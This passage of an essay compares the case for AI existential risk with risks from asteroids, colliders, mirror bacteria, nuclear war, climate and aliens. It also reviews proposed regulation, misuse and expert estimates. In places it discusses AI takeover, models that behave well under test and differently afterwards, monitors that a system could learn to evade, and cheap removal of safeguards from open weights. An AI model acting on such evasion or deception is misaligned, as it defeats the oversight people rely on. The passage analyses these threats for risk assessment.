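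Amodei himself says that voluntary measures aren't enough, since a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the law he proposes for the leading developers:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block unacceptably dangerous ones.
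- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The first of these would have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, whereas a rule about releases would not. But each assessment still covers only one model. As reported, the proposal sets no limit on the total risk from all the models and gives no values for the thresholds.

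The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord followed a summer of incidents, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Its controls would make sense for any powerful technology, whether or not it thinks like a person.

OpenAI's latest proposal comes closer to the worry about minds that people can't understand. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and suggested that society could relax these limits as safety improves. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports their argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This concern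 is about how far ahead of people an AI is, so it applies even to an AI that reasons entirely in human concepts, which could still reason too fast and at too great a length for anyone to follow.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity and other tests to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave a 25% probability to the fragment that came next would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2. The measure is easy to compute, but it doesn't show a model's goals or whether people can follow its reasoning. OpenAI says the criteria for passing the first threshold should therefore focus on how well people can monitor the model.

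## How does the case compare with other catastrophic risks?

People have worried before that technology could cause human extinction. Physicists once had to work out whether a nuclear bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and later whether a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Other threats, such as asteroids, come from nature. Ranking all these dangers by estimated probability can hide large differences in the arguments behind the estimates, because an estimate based on a count of craters and one based on a guess can be the same number.

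### A danger people can count

Sixty-six million years ago, an asteroid about 10 km wide struck what is now Mexico, and most dinosaurs died out. Craters on the Earth and the Moon record how often objects of various sizes have hit, so scientists can estimate the risk from past frequencies. They can also search for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. Astronomers believe they have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids at least 10 km wide, and they know of none that will hit us in the next century. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact, or one in 10 million per century.

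Scientists also understand how asteroid impacts happen. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Asteroids don't adapt to such tests, so engineers could use the results to help deflect a dangerous one.

AI has no record like this, and past systems are a poor sample of future ones because developers keep making them more capable.

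### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a danger whose likelihood they could not estimate from how often it had happened before. Air is mostly nitrogen, and a hot enough explosion could make some nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse in the surrounding air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

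The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this in 1946. Scientists had made earlier calculations, but by then they had already exploded the first bomb. The three compared the rate at which fusion would release energy with the rate at which hot air would lose it. The reaction could spread only if:

energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed values that exaggerated the danger. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could have reached the most worrying temperatures, and a fireball that large would also lose energy in another way. They still thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and the experimental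 evidence was poor.

Later work supported them. In 1979, two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans would need to contain about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, for a bomb to ignite them. The bomb would also need to be about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest one ever tested.

Physicists could settle this question because it came down to a comparison between two quantities, and they knew enough about nuclear reactions to say what the worst case was. For AI, there is no agreed quantity that has to exceed another before a system can seize control, and it is unclear what a worst-case assumption about its abilities would be.

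### What cosmic rays reveal about colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened in New York State in 2000, smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it opened, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three ways the collider might destroy the Earth. It might create a black hole, tip empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

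A strangelet made in a collider would be dangerous only if large amounts of strange matter were stable, very small lumps of it could survive for a while, the collider could make such lumps, and the lumps had a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to consider each of these conditions unlikely.

They also looked at collisions that happen without us. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon about 10²⁸ times in ways comparable to collisions at an older, less powerful machine, and the Moon is still there. To find out whether empty space is stable, they used a count of about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's, in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. If none of the natural collisions caused a disaster, the risk from all of RHIC's is at most about:

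(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The evidence about strangelets had gaps. Someone could dismiss the Moon's survival as evidence of safety by assuming that strangelets form only from gold nuclei, only at RHIC's energies or higher, and only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues replied that no limit on the risk is possible if people may assume arbitrarily bad physics. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) described possible flaws in the limits based on observation, but noted that these flaws didn't affect the theoretical arguments.

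The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) renewed the concern that a collider could create dangerous black holes. Physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out what would happen if they didn't evaporate. Cosmic rays would create such black holes too, and the Earth would have trapped many of them long ago if they had an electric charge. Since the Earth has survived, charged ones must be harmless.

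Neutral black holes are harder to rule out, because those made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth while slower ones from the LHC stayed inside it. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. The danger depends on the distance below which gravity would depart from its familiar form. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so no distance leaves the Earth in danger.

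AI has no comparable natural experiment. The closest is the evolution of humans, which is a single case and went badly for many other animals.

The argument about bad physics does have a parallel, though, because someone can always suppose that an AI will behave well in every test and become dangerous afterwards. Physicists could reject a similar assumption about strangelets because they don't expect the laws of physics to change suddenly between similar collisions. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model will generalize, and a capable AI might have a reason to behave differently during tests.

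### When the safety argument is wrong

A risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ looks negligible, but the people who calculated it could have made a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that an expert's figure is really the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

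The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. That is almost all of the total risk, which is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

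A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The flaw may be in the theory, the model that applies it or the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20–40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had also produced the argument about the atmosphere, overlooked what one form of lithium would do in the Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4–8 they had predicted.

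The RHIC review also had a flaw. It used natural collisions as evidence that empty space is stable, but overlooked a selection effect. If such collisions could destroy everything around them, only people in places that had escaped would be alive to count them, and they would see no past disaster however dangerous the collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. That is still reassuring, but it is more than a trillion trillion times the limit from simply counting collisions.

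*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC's safety assessment is wrong, and says this chance should dominate any upper limit on the risk. The actual risk could be lower than that limit, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100 and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in a million, the added risk is 1 in 100 million.

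Having several independent arguments reduces the problem. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument have this advantage, though arguments that share a theory aren't fully independent.

The same doubt applies to people who predict disaster. Suppose an argument implies that AI is 99% likely to cause extinction, but there is a 90% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is. The total is:

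0.99 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14.4%

Allowing for a flaw in the argument cuts this estimate to about a seventh, whereas it multiplied the one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong may therefore still have reason to think the risk is substantial. Even if a flaw in their argument would leave a risk of only 0.1%, the total would be about 10%.

AI developers increasingly write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a seven-component fragment of one. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a person had to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). According to the paper, people probably can't be that confident about uncertain future events. It recommends appointing challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

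A case for disaster also gets weaker with each uncertain premise. Someone who gives each of the four factual premises about unlike minds an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 41% chance.

### Mirror bacteria

A closer comparison with AI is the mirror bacterium, an organism that nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things generally use only one. For example, they build proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond to it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

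In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. Some of them had been working towards creating such life, but according to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), they publicly abandoned that work because mirror bacteria might spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction.

Mirror life resembles AI in that people would have to build it, might be unable to undo a mistake, and have only indirect evidence of the danger beforehand. But biologists can safely test parts of the argument that it is dangerous by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, without making anything alive. They also know fairly clearly where to stop, which is before creating a living mirror cell, and they lose little by stopping there. AI developers don't know which training run would cross the equivalent point, and they would give up enormous revenue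 by stopping well short of it.

### Nuclear war and climate change

Nuclear weapons are known to work, and countries have about 12,000 of them. The main uncertainties are how a war would start and how much worse its indirect effects would be than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, but estimates depend on how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and nobody can test them by experiment. Nielsen says it is debated whether a major nuclear exchange could destroy humanity.

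Human opponents in a nuclear conflict can also adapt to defences. If one country builds a missile shield, its enemy can build more missiles or find a way around it. However, deterrence relies on knowing what the opponent fears, and leaders on both sides usually want their families and countries to survive. An AI with unfamiliar goals might be much harder to deter, because people might not know what losses it would try to avoid.

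Scientists have measured the cause of climate change and much of its effect. In 2021, the United Nations climate panel judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the planet by 2–5 °C. Better observations and studies of past climates can narrow the range. It is much less clear how even extreme warming would lead to extinction rather than to famine, migration and war. The climate doesn't adapt to people's plans, and people get decades of warning. Governments have still acted slowly, which shows that clear evidence of a danger doesn't guarantee a timely response.

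### Should we build AI faster because of aliens?

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) offers a thought experiment about minds from other planets. He expects any advanced civilization we meet to be an AI. If civilizations tend to develop superintelligence, those with a head start of millions of years should already have it.

He gives two reasons why such an AI might attack us. One is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. No civilization can be sure that another is peaceful, and a weaker one might suddenly overtake it, so each has a reason to hide and to destroy any other it discovers. The other is that resources are finite, so a civilization that doesn't expand may lose out to one that does.

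In Naudé's game-theoretic model, striking first is the best strategy because an alien civilization gains something by destroying us and nothing by leaving us alone. The best strategy could change if contact were valuable, or if an attack revealed the attacker's position to others, a danger Naudé mentions.

There is no evidence that these civilizations exist. Naudé considers it almost certain that we aren't alone because the universe may have more than 7 × 10²⁰ rocky planets. But a large number of planets, like a large number of possible minds, isn't enough to show this. If each planet has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of producing intelligent life, we should expect fewer than one to do so. Finding life elsewhere would help settle the question, but if we keep detecting nothing, many explanations would remain possible.

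One explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilizations is that every civilization builds an AI that destroys it. Naudé takes this as a reason to worry about AI on Earth. But it doesn't explain the lack of signs very well, since an AI that killed its makers could still spread through the galaxy.

Naudé concludes that developing AI faster may be a wise precaution, because people may need it to detect and resist an alien AI, and without it humanity might eventually die out anyway. But he cites an estimate that we should meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. If one is equally likely to arrive in any year until then, the chance that it arrives during a particular 100-year delay is one in 5 million. If rushing added even one percentage point to the risk that our own AI destroys us, it would add 50,000 times as much risk as it could remove.

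Naudé warns that people may be projecting their own rivalries onto alien minds. A superintelligence might prefer to cooperate with others or avoid them, or it might explore the universe from home with instruments we can't imagine. The less its mind resembles ours, the less we can learn about it from games that assume human-style competition.

### Eight threats compared

| Threat | Evidence | Is the mechanism known? | Does it adapt to defences? | Could people reverse it? |
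|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Craters and tracked orbits | Yes | No | No, but they might prevent it by deflecting the asteroid |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Nuclear physics and experiments | Yes, and calculations rule it out | No | No |
| Particle colliders | Theory, and the survival of stars and the Moon | Only in speculative theories | No | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Known biology, but no living example | Largely, though untested as a whole | Yes, by evolving | Probably not, once they had spread |
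| Nuclear war | Existing weapons, two wartime uses and several false alarms | Yes for mass death, disputed for extinction | Yes, through human planning | Survivors might rebuild |
| Extreme climate change | Measurements and past climates | Yes for warming, unclear for extinction | No | Only very slowly |
| Hostile extraterrestrials | None | No | Presumably, through planning | Probably not |
| AI minds unlike ours | Misbehaviour by existing systems, but no attempted takeover | Partly | Possibly, through planning | Probably not, once people had lost control |

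The evidence for AI risk is much weaker than the evidence about asteroids or the atmosphere, but it is better than the evidence for hostile extraterrestrials, because researchers can study real AI systems that pursue unintended goals and take resources they weren't given. Unlike most other threats, AI might also adapt, which makes past safety a weaker guide. A century of successful asteroid tracking would still be informative in the next century, but a method of monitoring AI might stop working once a system had learned to evade it.

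No single experiment is likely to settle the question. A tested theory of how training shapes goals would help most, along with interpretability tools that researchers had checked on models with known hidden goals. The case for danger would be much weaker if both kept working as models became more capable, and stronger if they kept failing or if a model seriously tried to escape control for its own purposes.

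### Misuse doesn't require an alien mind

Nielsen considers the misuse of obedient AI a more fundamental danger than rogue AI. He starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some cheap, easily made technology could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows whether such a "recipe for ruin" exists. If it does, a superintelligence that speeds up science might help someone find it.

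Some people would use a means of causing catastrophe if they had one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, first predicted the apocalypse, and its leaders later tried to cause one. Nielsen reports that their attacks with nerve gas and other weapons killed dozens of people. The cult's members included scientists, but they weren't skilled enough to do what they intended. Nielsen fears that AI will give such groups the skill they lack.

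An aligned AI would presumably refuse to help, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. Armies and makers of open models may disagree with today's companies about what an AI should refuse to do. People with access to a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that doing this to one open model cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen adds that some alignment research makes AI more useful and so speeds up the development of dangerous abilities.

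Nielsen's argument is less convincing where it treats knowledge as the main obstacle. He mentions at least two people who produced plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because the necessary material was hard to get. Governments can restrict materials and equipment even when information spreads, and defenders can use AI too. Nielsen accepts that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, but he doubts that institutions could adapt quickly enough to superintelligence.

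Misuse might cause a catastrophe earlier than a rogue AI could, because the AI would need fewer abilities if a person made the plan and left it only the difficult technical work. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges by carrying out a plan its makers had devised. But most people who want power also want to survive and have someone to rule, so misuse may be more likely to lead to permanent tyranny than to extinction, though such tyranny could also be an existential catastrophe.

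### Collapse through many smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker, with accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, many AI systems could cause smaller harms that make one another worse, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Hackers can get in through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and countries that can't cooperate go to war.

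One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but not that they are irreversible, since most economies recovered within a few years. Connections can also let undamaged regions help damaged ones. Her scenario illustrates how a collapse might happen without showing how likely one is, and it also needs an enormous cyberattack, which is close to a decisive event itself.

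The distinction is still useful, because the two kinds of risk call for different precautions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, with strict rules and international monitoring. For accumulative risks, she wants bodies that watch particular parts of society and share what they find. Vredenburgh adds that a technical plateau, one of the ways humanity could survive in Cappelen and colleagues' model, wouldn't protect us from accumulative risk, because society could become dangerously dependent on AI even if it never became powerful enough to take over.

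The same danger can be both decisive and accumulative. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as an example of decisive risk because a few people could start it deliberately. Kasirzadeh compares the slow build-up of nuclear weapons to accumulative risk. AI could also combine the two if years of growing dependence on it made a sudden takeover easier.

Neither misuse nor accumulative collapse requires AI to think unlike humans. A system with entirely human concepts could write propaganda, replace workers or help a terrorist. But AI that thinks differently would make some of these dangers harder to manage. Engineers might not anticipate errors that no person would make, and a government that tested its hospitals and power grid against familiar problems could miss a new kind of failure.

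### What experts estimate

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The two estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

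In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, debate their risk estimates for months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The median estimates for extinction from nuclear war by the same date were 0.55% among specialists in that subject and 0.074% among superforecasters. The debates did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

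In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates for the next hundred years. He put the existential risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000.

Unlike the impact rate for asteroids, these figures don't come from counting past events. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply. The estimates also cover different outcomes and periods, and all predate the incidents of 2026. Averaging them wouldn't make them as reliable as an observed frequency, because people who have read the same arguments can all make the same mistake.

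Nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction if it comes true, but Ord and colleagues suggest testing such estimates by what they imply about smaller, more common events. The 2022 tournament allowed a rough version of this test. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups apparently underestimated how fast AI would improve, though this doesn't show whether they also underestimated how dangerous it would become.
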